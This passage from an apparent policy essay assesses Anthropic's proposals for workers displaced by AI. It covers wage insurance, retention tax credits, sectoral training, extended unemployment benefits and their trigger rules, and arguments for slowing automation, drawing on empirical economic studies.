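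The old American rules would also exclude many of the people most exposed to AI, who tend to be well paid. A programmer whose salary fell from $130,000 to $80,000 would get nothing, because the new salary is above the $50,000 limit. The payment limit is out of date too. The U.S. Department of Labor's *When 20 CFR 618 Applies* lists it as $10,000 under the 2002 rules, $12,000 under the 2009 rules and $10,000 under the most recent ones. Consumer prices have risen more than 80% since 2002.

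### What the American scheme achieved

The best evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which uses the age limit to measure the scheme's effect. Once the Department of Labor accepted that trade had caused a layoff, everyone who lost a job in it could get retraining and longer unemployment benefits, but only those who were at least 50 when they started a new job could get wage insurance. People just over and just under 50 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden jump in employment at that age is probably due to wage insurance.

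Americans can also qualify for disability insurance more easily from the age of 50, which leads some of them to stop working. Hyman and colleagues estimated this effect from workers whose applications for trade assistance the department had rejected, and who therefore could not get wage insurance at any age. Two years after the layoff, employment jumped by 8.8 percentage points at the age limit among the accepted workers and dropped by 7.7 points among the rejected ones. If employment among the accepted workers would have dropped by the same amount without wage insurance, the insurance raised it by the sum of the two, about 16.5 points.

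The sample covers 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms who lost their jobs in the years through 2013. Wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect was gone by the end of the fourth. Over the four years, eligible workers earned about $18,300 more than the $68,600 they would otherwise have earned, a 27% gain, not counting the insurance payments. They also spent nearly four fewer months out of work.

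Wage insurance helped people find jobs sooner, but it didn't make them more likely to find one eventually. Their new jobs paid about as well as those of people without wage insurance, which is surprising because the scheme encourages people to accept lower pay. Hyman and colleagues think people were willing to take less, but made up for it by finding work before the offers got worse.

About half of the estimated effect depends on the assumption that the rejected workers show what would have happened without wage insurance. A 7.7-point drop is large for disability rules to explain, but the explanation is more believable because Hyman and colleagues found a similar drop among accepted workers at 55, when the disability rules loosen again and wage insurance doesn't change. They also concentrated on firms where they expected many workers to use the scheme. The four-year gain ranged from about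 $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly they chose the firms. Even $12,000 is a very good result for a programme of this kind.

### Why it may pay for itself

When people return to work sooner, the government pays less in unemployment benefits and collects more income tax. Hyman and colleagues estimate that this saves $10,818 per eligible worker. They put average payments at about $2,970, allowing for the many workers who had never heard of the scheme, and administration at $149. This leaves the government with a net gain of about $7,700 per eligible worker. The scheme would still cover its costs if the savings were 70% smaller, or if the calculation left out the rejected workers.

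A wage insurance scheme for AI would probably save less on unemployment benefits. Lower benefit payments made up slightly more than half of the trade programme's savings, and its workers could draw benefits for far longer than the usual 26 weeks. Under ordinary rules, someone who finds work after nine months instead of twelve saves the government nothing in benefits, because their benefits have already run out. But the extra tax alone would still exceed the cost if people responded as they did in the trade programme. Hyman and colleagues' simulations suggest that they nearly would, since shortening benefits to 26 weeks reduced the effect on time out of work by less than 7%.

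A bigger uncertainty is how the scheme would work on a larger scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to consider the scheme when setting wages. If every displaced worker could get it, some employers might offer less, knowing that the government would make up half of the cut. People who hurried back to work might also take jobs that others would have filled, as happened with job-search help in France. Hyman and colleagues accept that their calculation would need to change for a much larger scheme.

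Paying the whole difference would at least double the payments, to about $6,000 per eligible worker. That would still be less than the estimated savings if workers kept looking for well-paid jobs even though they had less to gain from them.

### Canada and Germany

Anthropic acknowledges that evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging. In the 1990s, Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen displaced workers in five cities 75% of their lost pay for two years, with modest effects. The offer was more generous than the American one, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. In the American study, more than 30% of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks.

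The American scheme also had a 26-week deadline until 2009, and few people received payments in those years. Low awareness probably contributed, as did a rule that made people choose between wage insurance and retraining.

Germany paid workers aged 50 or over half of the difference between their old and new wages in the first year and 30% in the second. They had to apply before starting the new job, and job centres did little to promote the scheme. In one experiment, researchers told some unemployed people about it. This raised awareness of the scheme but barely increased its use, so the estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to be useful. Earlier German evaluations had found very small effects.

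Most of these explanations come from Hyman and colleagues, who have an interest in showing that their own result is more reliable. A randomised trial like Canada's is normally stronger evidence than a comparison around an age limit, but a scheme that few people can use will look ineffective whatever its merits. Evidence from a separate Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, is consistent with this. The project covered half the gap between a person's earnings and a fixed target, allowed a year to find full-time work, and had effects much like those in the American study, although its participants were single parents on welfare.

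### Reviving the scheme

The American scheme has taken no new groups of workers since 1 July 2022, when Trade Adjustment Assistance began to close under a 2015 law (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In March 2026, Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to renew it. Her office's announcement, *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), gives the average benefit as $50,000 in extra earnings over ten years. That figure is for the whole programme, which spent most of its money on training and longer unemployment benefits.

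Renewing the trade programme would not by itself help people who lose work to AI. Investigators had to decide whether trade had caused each layoff, which was difficult when a firm had also automated, and over the programme's life they accepted about 61% of petitions. Deciding whether AI had caused a layoff would be even harder. Covering everyone who is laid off, whatever the reason, would be simpler, and Anthropic's wording allows for it.

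The idea has had supporters since the 1980s. One of them, the economist Robert Litan, has proposed a costed scheme for workers affected by AI, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

### Paying employers to keep people

Anthropic also suggests multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move workers into "substantially different roles" instead of dismissing them. The main problem is that the government can't tell which jobs a company would have kept anyway.

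In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, AI makes 100 existing roles unnecessary. Without a credit, the company would move 50 of the affected workers to new roles and dismiss the other 50. With a credit of $10,000 per worker, it would move 20 more. The cost of each job saved depends heavily on which workers qualify for the credit.

| | Credit for every worker kept | Credit only for workers moved to new roles |
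|---|---|---|
| Workers the credit covers | 970 | 70 |
| Total cost | $9.7 million | $700,000 |
| Jobs saved | 20 | 20 |
| Cost per job saved | $485,000 | $35,000 |

Anthropic has sensibly chosen the narrower version. But a company can give an old job a new title, and a tax inspector would have trouble proving that the role had not substantially changed. Employers also ignore rules that nobody enforces. American law requires 60 days' notice of many large layoffs, but in a 2003 report that Anthropic cites, government auditors found that employers had given notice in only about a third of the cases that seemed to require it.

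The United States tried broad job subsidies during the pandemic. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the government made loans to small businesses and forgave most of them. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23–34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went mostly to business owners and shareholders.

The Employee Retention Credit, which Congress created in March 2020, is closer to Anthropic's idea and had worse problems. In 2021 it was worth up to $7,000 per employee each quarter. Businesses qualified if their revenue had fallen sharply or a government order had disrupted their work. All but the larger ones could claim for their whole staff, even if no job was at risk, and businesses could file claims years later. Promoters, who often took a share of the refund, advertised the credit heavily until the Internal Revenue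 Service (IRS) stopped processing new claims in September 2023. After reviewing more than a million claims, the IRS reported in June 2024 that 10–20% showed clear signs of error and another 60–70% carried an unacceptable level of risk. Not all of these were fraudulent, but even an honest claim filed in 2023 for 2021 wages is unlikely to have saved a job, unless the employer was counting on the money when it paid them.

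A new credit could avoid some of this by requiring companies to register a worker's move in advance. The IRS could check payroll records a year later, before paying the credit.

### Lessons from Italian short-time work

Even without fraud, a subsidy can keep people in the wrong jobs. The best evidence comes from short-time work, in which a company cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. In a 2023 paper, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's scheme during the Great Recession. Eligibility depended on a company's size and industry, so they could compare similar companies that did and did not qualify.

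Companies that used the scheme cut hours per worker by about 40%, and the number of people they employed was higher by a similar proportion. The scheme did save jobs, then, by spreading a smaller amount of work over more people. If headcount rises by 40% while hours per person fall by 40%, total hours fall by 16%:

1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

The subsidy's value depended on how long the slump lasted. In a short slump, a healthy company that is low on cash may dismiss people it will soon need again, and a subsidy prevents those layoffs. But the Italian scheme attracted companies with low productivity. When the slump persisted, it kept workers in those companies and made it harder for more productive ones to hire.

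Unlike an Italian factory in 2009, a company that replaces staff with AI usually isn't waiting for customers to come back, and it may be growing and have plenty of cash. The usual case for short-time work therefore doesn't apply. A retention credit has to be justified by the time it gives people to adapt, or by the theory that companies automate too fast because they ignore the cost to workers. The credit could also hurt young people, for example if a company moves its experienced bookkeepers into jobs that it would otherwise have advertised to graduates.

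### Retraining in general

Government retraining programmes have often had disappointing results. The best-known American trial tested programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main federal training law of the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites either to an offer of a place or to a comparison group. Over the next 30 months, adult women offered a place earned about 10% more than those in the comparison group and adult men about 5% more, but people under 22 gained nothing.

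Those applicants were poor, and most had not lost a steady job. A later trial of the programmes that replaced JTPA included displaced workers. Help from a career counsellor raised earnings, but adding money for training made no detectable difference after 30 months.

David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2018, when they reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes around the world. On average, the programmes raised the share of participants in work by only about 2 percentage points in the first year after they ended, but about 9 points after more than two years. The effects of training grew more over time than those of job-search help, and programmes had larger effects in recessions. However, most of the studies were not randomised trials, and training did less for older workers. Retraining that appears to have failed after a year may still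 help later, but that delay is a problem when the technology changes every few months.

The trade programme is another exception to the poor record of retraining. Hyman found in 2018 that its training produced about $2.70 of benefit for each dollar of net public cost, which is good for adult training. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, the choice between them could depend on the person. For example, a 58-year-old has little time to recover the cost of a two-year course and may prefer to go straight into a new job.

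### Training for particular employers

Anthropic wants its training grants to go to programmes that work with employers who are hiring and prepare people for specific jobs in demand. The evidence for such programmes is much better. In WorkAdvance, a trial that began in 2011, four organisations in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma trained low-income adults for work in fields such as information technology, health care and manufacturing. About 2,500 people took part, half of them in the comparison group.

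In the second year, people in the programme earned about 14% more than the comparison group. Results varied widely between organisations. Per Scholas in the Bronx, which trained people for computer support jobs, raised earnings by about a quarter, while another New York provider, which began with training in environmental clean-up, had no clear effect. The training cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 a person, so the gains at Per Scholas would cover that within a couple of years. Lawrence Katz and colleagues examined WorkAdvance together with similar trials and found gains ranging from just over 10% to more than 30%.

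Katz and colleagues found that the gains came largely from moving people into better-paid industries, and less from increasing how many people had jobs. Participants earned certificates that employers recognised, and programme staff introduced them to companies that might not otherwise have considered them. General courses teach skills but often leave people to find interested employers themselves.

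The organisations also chose their students carefully, and only about one applicant in five enrolled. The lottery took place after this selection, so the selection does not bias the results, but the trial provides little evidence about how the training would affect the other four. A government that offered the same training to everyone would probably see smaller gains.

These results are the best answer to Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, who argue in *Government Won’t Help AI Job Transition* that past programmes have done little for people changing jobs while raising costs for everyone else. Their complaint is fair about much general retraining but wrong about the better sectoral programmes. They also warn that safety nets could "idle millions of workers", but wage insurance pays only people who have gone back to work.

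### Licences and job matching

Some of the jobs that AI has affected least require a licence, including nursing and, in most of the country, electrical work. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license more heavily than others. They estimated that licensing raises wages but cuts employment in the occupation by more than a quarter, leaving workers and consumers together worse off. Anthropic would give states money to recognise each other's licences or shorten the path to qualifying, without changing what licensed workers may do or who supervises them. Mutual recognition mostly helps people who already have a licence and want to move to another state. For a 45-year-old accountant who would like to become an electrician, the bigger obstacle is four or five years of apprenticeship, some of which is justified.

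Job-matching platforms are cheap but help only a little. In a trial with about 300 job seekers in Edinburgh, Michèle Belot and colleagues suggested occupations related to the ones people were already considering. Those who had been searching narrowly got more interviews. Thomas Le Barbanchon and colleagues tested personalised recommendations at a much larger scale, on Sweden's largest job board, and found that they raised employment by 0.6% over six months, or six more people in work for every 1,000 who would have been anyway. That gain is worth having because each extra recommendation costs almost nothing, but it would be barely noticeable in a wave of layoffs.

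### If AI also changes the next job

When imports closed an American furniture factory, its workers could look for jobs in warehouses, hospitals or construction, which mostly did not face the same competition. AI could affect both a bookkeeper's old job and the office jobs she would naturally try next. Nearly all the evidence on wage insurance, retention credits and retraining comes from places where workers still had other jobs to move to, so it may not apply to job losses from AI.

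The workers in Hyman and colleagues' study of wage insurance lost their jobs when national unemployment was mostly between 7% and 10%. The scheme worked about as well in counties with high unemployment as in those with low unemployment, so it does not need a booming job market. But those workers were looking for jobs in a recovering economy, and the scheme didn't change where they looked. About two-thirds of them switched industry within four years, with or without wage insurance.

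Amodei wrote in the same footnote that wage insurance gives people an extra incentive to move to a new job and start training for a "new career ladder", but Hyman and colleagues looked for signs of such career changes and found none. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry or move to another county, and their pay didn't grow faster afterwards. Younger workers might respond differently, since they have more years to benefit from a change. For now, the evidence supports wage insurance as a way to get people back to work quickly. If the quickest job to get is one that AI will soon take over too, the worker may be laid off again with her $10,000 already spent.

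Sectoral training is even more sensitive to the choice of occupation. The most successful part of WorkAdvance trained people for computer support, and AI can now do much of that work. The method may still be sound, but the course that worked best then could be a bad choice now. Programmes that last a few months and change their subjects as employers' needs change are less risky than long degrees, and grants could require them to publish graduates' earnings every year.

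### Tools to withdraw if the jobs do not return

A retention credit shows why Anthropic expects to phase out some of these measures if displacement proves enduring. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and AI has reduced the value of her work to $45,000. A credit of $15,000 keeps her employed. If the value of her work then falls to $10,000, the credit has to rise to $50,000. The government is then paying for most of her income through her employer, who decides whether she gets it, while people without jobs get nothing from the credit.

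She might still prefer the job, and Anthropic argues that there is dignity in work. But a subsidised job with little to do is a poor source of dignity, and it takes up time she could spend on training or caring for a relative. Companies that receive the credit will lobby to keep it, so Congress should write an end date into the law from the start.

In tier 3, Anthropic would instead raise the limits on wage insurance and extend it. This is hard to reconcile with its recommendation, in the same tier, to move unemployment benefits gradually towards the same amount for everyone because paying people according to their old earnings becomes harder to defend as the years pass. Wage insurance also pays people according to their old earnings. Of two people doing the same $42,000 job, it pays $9,000 a year to the one who used to earn $60,000 and nothing to the one who has always earned $42,000. That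 is easy to justify for two years, as help with a sudden loss. If the old salaries are never coming back, it would be fairer to top up low pay regardless of what someone earned before, as the earned income tax credit already does for many American families.

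## Longer unemployment benefits and a slower pace of layoffs

For unemployment of about 10%, Anthropic mainly proposes extending unemployment benefits automatically and on the same terms in every state. It also proposes special help for workers in the hardest-hit industries and monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out. If jobs were still being lost faster than the economy could adapt, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to get companies to replace workers more slowly.

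Unemployment benefits partly substitute for delaying layoffs, because a worker who can pay her rent while she looks for a job has less need of a law that postpones her dismissal. The case for slowing AI therefore depends partly on how well unemployment insurance works, and it worked unevenly in the last two big downturns.

### What unemployment insurance pays, and to whom

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance programme under broad federal rules and funds regular benefits with a tax on employers. To qualify, people must have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over a recent 12-month period, and be looking for work. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), the limits range from 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina, under certain economic conditions,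 to 30 in Massachusetts. The average claim lasts about 15 weeks.

Most states replace half of a person's former pay, up to a weekly maximum. The average payment was about $475 a week in early 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) lists maximums from $235 in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts. These maximums hurt well-paid office workers most. In the table, both states are assumed to replace half of pay up to their maximums.

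| Former salary | Weekly benefit in Mississippi | Weekly benefit in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $235 (31% of pay) | $385 (50%) |
| $60,000 | $235 (20%) | $577 (50%) |
| $130,000 | $235 (9%) | $1,051 (42%) |

Anthropic's proposal for this tier would extend how long benefits last, so a programmer in Mississippi would still get 9% of her old pay, but for more weeks. Brookings describes proposals by others to raise benefits for white-collar workers whose jobs are vulnerable to AI.

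Many people without work get no unemployment benefits. The self-employed, including many freelancers and gig workers, are the largest excluded group. People who resigned without good cause usually can't claim either, nor can graduates who have never had a job. An average of 1.9 million people claimed each week in fiscal year 2025, about a quarter of the 7.3 million who were unemployed in May 2026.

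### How the extension switches on and off

In 1970 Congress created the Extended Benefits programme, which adds up to 13 or 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment. The programme uses two measures of unemployment. The total unemployment rate is a three-month average of the familiar survey-based rate. The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers in covered jobs who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. Every state must apply the trigger in the first row of the table, and the others are optional.

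| Measure | Minimum level | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Total rate | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | Up to 20 |

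The comparison with earlier years is called the look-back. For the total rate, a state only has to beat the lower of the two earlier figures:

current rate ≥ 1.1 × lower of the rates one and two years ago

This works for an ordinary recession, in which unemployment jumps and then falls. It fails if AI pushes unemployment up and the jobs don't come back, for example if a state's rate goes from 4.5% to 10% and stays there.

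| Year | Unemployment | Lower rate of the previous two years | Rate needed for 20 extra weeks | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 8% | Off |
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 8% | On |
| 2 | 10% | 4.5% | 8% | On |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 11% | Off |

Jobs are as hard to find in year 3 as in year 1, but the state loses the extension because unemployment has stopped rising. The compulsory trigger also fails then, because it requires the rate to be 120% of its earlier level, and a constant rate can't meet that test. The optional 6% trigger doesn't compare the rate with earlier years, but the insured rate leaves out everyone who has moved from regular to extended benefits. If displaced workers stay jobless for a long time, that rate falls even though none of them has found work.

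Something very similar happened after 2010. Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, and 33 states adopted the change, according to Isaacs's *Unemployment Insurance* (2012). This delayed the problem by about a year. In December 2011, The Christian Science Monitor's *Unemployment benefits 101* quoted George Wentworth of the National Employment Law Project, who pointed out that states would next need a four-year look-back. They didn't get it, and by mid-August 2012 no state qualified through the optional total-rate triggers.

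California lost its extended unemployment benefits in May 2012, when its unemployment rate was 10.9%. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly 100,000 people there stopped receiving payments. The state's insured unemployment rate was 3.89%. Counting people on extended benefits would have raised it to 7.56%, enough to keep the programme running until about September. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *230,000 long-term unemployed lost jobless benefits this week* reported that more than 400,000 people in 25 states had lost extended benefits since the start of that year. Payments stop at once when a state no longer qualifies, even for people partway through their extra weeks.

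The insured rate caused problems again during the pandemic. Minnesota ended its extension in December 2020 because its insured rate had fallen to 4.80%. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate was 7.41% and rising when people on extensions were included. They found that extensions ended prematurely in this way in 33 states and territories, affecting more than 300,000 people, though later federal extensions helped some of them.

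Anthropic criticises the triggers for starting late and unevenly, and a uniform rule would fix the unevenness. Only ten states had adopted the total-rate triggers before the pandemic, probably in part because states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits. But Anthropic's framework doesn't mention the look-back, which would do the most harm in the kind of lasting displacement Anthropic worries about. A uniform, automatic trigger that kept the look-back would still cut people off, and would do so everywhere at the same time.

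A bill that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Donald Beyer, both Democrats, introduced in July 2025 would have the federal government pay the whole cost of extended unemployment benefits. It would add weeks of benefits at four unemployment thresholds between 5.5% and 8.5%, with up to 52 extra weeks at the highest. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* has a better rule for ending the extra benefits. A fall in unemployment would count only if the share of prime-age adults with a job had also risen, so a state wouldn't lose benefits because discouraged people had stopped looking for work.

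Even if the trigger never switched off, a person's benefits would end after 46 weeks (26 regular and 20 extra). Anthropic expects job searches in tier 3 to last more than a year or two.

The framework's timing is also odd. An automatic trigger is useful only if Congress passes it before the emergency, and 10% is well above the 6.5% at which the optional trigger already starts to help. The reform belongs in tier 1, with the policies that Anthropic wants now.

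### Whether longer benefits discourage work

The effect of longer benefits on unemployment is hard to measure because high unemployment causes the extension. A simple comparison would show that states with longer benefits have more people out of work, even if the benefits had no effect.

Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019), in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, got around this by using errors in the early unemployment estimates that determine which states qualify. Statisticians later revise these estimates. If two states both have 6.3% unemployment but the first estimate for one of them is 6.6%, that state gets 13 extra weeks of benefits by mistake, and any later difference between the two states is probably due to the benefits. The three economists concluded that the extensions of the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage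 points, or about 500,000 people in today's labour force. The recession itself raised the rate by about five points.

Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues estimated much larger effects by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. They argued that generous benefits push up wages and lead employers to create fewer jobs. Christopher Boone and colleagues later compared border counties too and found little effect on employment. On the whole, the evidence favours Anthropic's view that extensions in a deep recession do little harm.

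The best pandemic evidence is about larger payments rather than longer ones. The federal government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from April to July 2020, and $300 a week later. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2022), Ganong, Greig and colleagues followed the bank accounts of millions of Chase customers as the supplements started and stopped, and compared people whose benefits changed by different amounts. For each 10% increase in benefits from the $600 supplement, spells of unemployment grew by only about 1%. The supplements explained about 5% of the shortfall in employment but more than 20% of the recovery in spending.

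Other people's jobs depend on what benefit recipients spend. Recipients spent 27 to 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month, even when the payments had left them with more savings than usual.

But Ganong and colleagues attribute the small effect on work largely to circumstances. Companies were recalling staff they had laid off, and the supplements were brief and came when jobs were hard to find anyway. In an AI-driven slump, supplements could again be brief and jobs scarce, at least at first. Neither study offers much evidence on how people would respond to permanent benefits at that level.

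A stronger reason to extend benefits is that households cut their spending when benefits end. Also using bank data, Ganong and Noel (2019) found in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* that household spending falls by about 6% when people lose their jobs and by about another 12% when their benefits run out. Recipients could see the second drop coming for months, yet most did not save enough to avoid it. They calculate that extending benefits does four times as much to steady households' spending as raising the weekly amount. That supports Anthropic's choice to lengthen benefits first, though longer benefits would not raise the weekly payment for the programmer on $235 a week.

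### What went wrong in 2020

States must also be able to deliver the money. In 2020, many states with outdated, overloaded computer systems paid benefits late. The delays were long enough that Ganong and colleagues could use them as an experiment, comparing people who were paid immediately with people who lost their jobs at the same time and had to wait.

Congress chose a flat $600 largely because many states' old systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each claimant's former pay. As a result, most recipients got more from unemployment benefits than they had earned at work, which made the policy easy to criticize.

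Emergency laws caused further delays. Congress has created temporary extra benefits nine times since 1958, most recently in 2020, and it let the Great Recession programme lapse five times. When two pandemic programmes lapsed in December 2020, Congress renewed them within days. But Bell and colleagues report that about 185,000 Californians whose benefits had ended could not claim again until March 2021.

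Paying benefits quickly makes it harder to pay them accurately. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits. Improper payments were a problem long before the pandemic, and have exceeded 10% of the total in most of the past 20 years. Anthropic wants systems that can check identities and compare claims across states in real time. This is one of its most useful proposals, because every larger programme in the framework needs a way to get money to the right people.

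The cost would be manageable. If unemployment reached 10% and half of the 17 million unemployed received $475 a week, benefits would cost about $210 billion a year:

8.5 million × $475 × 52 ≈ $210 billion

This would be more than five times the $37.7 billion that states paid in regular benefits in fiscal year 2025, but only about 0.7% of GDP. Existing employer taxes could not cover it. At the end of June 2026, California still owed the federal government $18.7 billion it had borrowed to pay benefits.

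### Payments for people without benefits

Anthropic proposes monthly payments to cover food, housing and health care. Displaced workers could get them once their unemployment insurance ran out. People entering the labour market could get them if they had searched for work for some time, had records to prove it, and still had no job. Payments would be higher for people who took jobs in fields with worker shortages, such as health care and child care.

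Including the second group makes this one of the few proposals that would directly help the young people struggling to get a first job in occupations exposed to AI. But Anthropic doesn't specify an amount, a time limit or a minimum job-search period, and someone who graduates when few employers are hiring would need to know all three.

The proposal also leaves a gap for freelancers. A freelance translator who loses her clients to AI usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so she has no benefits to exhaust, and she isn't new to the labour market. Under the framework, she would apparently have to wait until tier 3, when Anthropic would extend the payments to people who never qualified for unemployment insurance. Including freelancers from the start would make more sense.

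Wyden and Beyer's bill would pay $250 a week to job seekers whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as the self-employed and people new to the workforce, if their income is below $184,500. A full year of payments would come to $13,000 per person, or $13 billion for every million recipients. The government would have to verify that freelancers had really lost work, which was one of the hardest parts of providing unemployment aid during the pandemic.

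Requiring proof of a job search is reasonable when there are jobs to find. If demand for labour stays low for years, the requirement becomes a formality, and people send applications that nobody will read and that AI may both write and reject.

### Unemployment as the trigger

Anthropic chose unemployment as its main trigger because it is widely understood and regularly measured, and because it "directly captures labor market health". The first two reasons are good, since voters know what 10% unemployment means and a politician can't easily dispute a number the government publishes every month. The third reason is more doubtful.

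Suppose AI displaced 10 million Americans, starting from the situation in May 2026. If they all looked for work, unemployment would rise from 4.3% to 10.2%, which is tier 2. If four million of them gave up looking, it would be only 8.0%:

(7.3 + 10 − 4) ÷ (170.1 − 4) ≈ 8.0%

The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. If enough people gave up looking, the rate would stay below the threshold for help, even though just as many people had lost their jobs. People are especially likely to give up if displacement lasts, because they will have learned that searching doesn't work. The share of all adults with a job avoids this error because it counts everyone without work, whether or not they are looking.

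The unemployment rate also doesn't reflect jobs getting worse. An accountant who now earns half as much, or who works 15 hours a week because she can't get more, still counts as employed. This is how office workers' pay could collapse while unemployment stayed low in one version of the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

The unemployment rate doesn't show why people lost their jobs. The cause hardly matters for unemployment insurance, because a laid-off worker needs money regardless, but it is very important for rules on the pace of automation. If a banking crisis pushed unemployment to 10%, limits on AI would do little to bring the jobs back and might delay the recovery. A trigger for those rules would therefore need some evidence that jobs were disappearing faster in occupations where companies were adopting AI.

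The gap between tiers 2 and 3 is also wide. Tier 3 begins above "historical peaks", which could mean the 10.8% unemployment of late 1982, the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. In today's labour force, those rates would put 18 million, 25 million or 43 million people out of work. Anthropic describes tier 3 as unemployment "at levels never before sustained", which suggests the 1933 peak, since the 2020 peak lasted only a few weeks. On that reading, unemployment could stay at 15% for years without triggering the long-term income support that Amodei thinks such an economy would probably need.

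Anthropic partly answers these objections. It wants governments to watch other signals too, such as wages and labour force participation, and it presents each tier as a way to give governments time to judge whether the next is necessary. The thresholds are therefore meant to guide decisions, not trigger policies automatically. That is sensible for new taxes or a basic income, which no legislature would adopt automatically. But longer unemployment benefits need an automatic trigger, and an extra signal can't provide one without a threshold. A simple improvement would be to start the extension if either unemployment rose past a set level or the employment rate of prime-age adults fell by a set amount.

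### Why slower automation might be better

Most economists are wary of slowing technology, because productivity is the main source of higher living standards. The papers that Anthropic cites find exceptions where workers can't adjust quickly and governments can't fully compensate them.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* starts from the fact that displaced workers take time to move to new jobs and can't easily borrow in the meantime. In an invented example, a company can replace a worker now or in a year. Waiting would cost the owner $25,000, and losing the job now would cost the worker $20,000 in income. Replacing her now saves more money than it loses, but she has no savings and would lose her home, so she would agree to repay $30,000 over the following years to keep the $20,000 today. Both could gain if he waited and she paid him later. No bank will finance this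 because she has no collateral, so the company automates too soon.

On this argument, a government can improve efficiency by slowing automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. But good unemployment insurance would solve much of the same problem by giving laid-off workers an income when they need it, and companies could automate immediately. Slowing AI is therefore a second-best policy, and its value depends on how many people unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

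In *Optimal Gradualism*, Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo make the related argument that fewer people suffer large losses when change is gradual, because more of them can retire, retrain or choose another occupation before their old one shrinks. At the normal rate of retirement, an occupation can shrink by a fifth in about nine years without layoffs. Lehr and Restrepo recommend temporary taxes on the new technology, to be phased out as workers adjust.

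However, it can do that only by hiring nobody. All of the harm would fall on young people, the group whose prospects in exposed occupations have already worsened. A law that restricted layoffs but ignored hiring could worsen their prospects further.

*Steering Technological Progress*, by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, focuses more on the kind of technology than on its speed. It argues that when redistribution is difficult, governments should favour innovations that raise demand for workers over those that replace them. This policy is easier to apply to a machine built for one purpose than to a general AI model. A hospital can use Claude to help nurses with their notes or to employ fewer clerks, and the tax office would have to distinguish these uses in order to favour the first.

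All three arguments depend on extra time helping workers. If AI can soon do the jobs that displaced workers would move into, delay gives them a few more years of wages but leaves them with the same problem afterward.

### Rules for every company

Anthropic says any such rules must apply to the whole field, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to others. Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 people, and AI lets each do the same work with 60. If one keeps everyone while the other cuts to 60, the first has to charge more to cover its higher costs. Its clients leave, and eventually it lays people off anyway, perhaps all 100. A rule that applied to both firms would remove much of the pressure to cut jobs quickly.

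A policy to slow job losses from AI would have to cover more than layoffs. A new accounting firm that started with ten people and a lot of AI could take older firms' clients without laying anyone off itself. Limits on AI use would cover the new firm too, but they would require much more intrusive regulation.

Anthropic names no specific rule for slowing layoffs, so nobody can yet say what its proposal would cost or whether it would work. Besides the retention tax credits it proposes for tier 1, the options include longer notice before layoffs, temporary taxes on AI use and higher charges on companies that dismiss people.

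The last of these already exists in a weak form. States charge employers more unemployment tax when their former employees claim more benefits, up to a maximum. Federal law requires states to tax at least the first $7,000 of each employee's pay, at a top rate of at least 5.4%. In a state that sets both at the minimum, an employer pays at most $378 per employee a year. A company that dismissed 400 of its 1,000 workers, each earning $60,000, would save $24 million a year in wages and pay at most about $227,000 a year in unemployment tax on the remaining 600. Raising the maximum would make companies bear more of the cost of their layoffs, without officials having to decide whether AI caused them. It might also make employers more reluctant to hire, which would hurt young workers looking for jobs.

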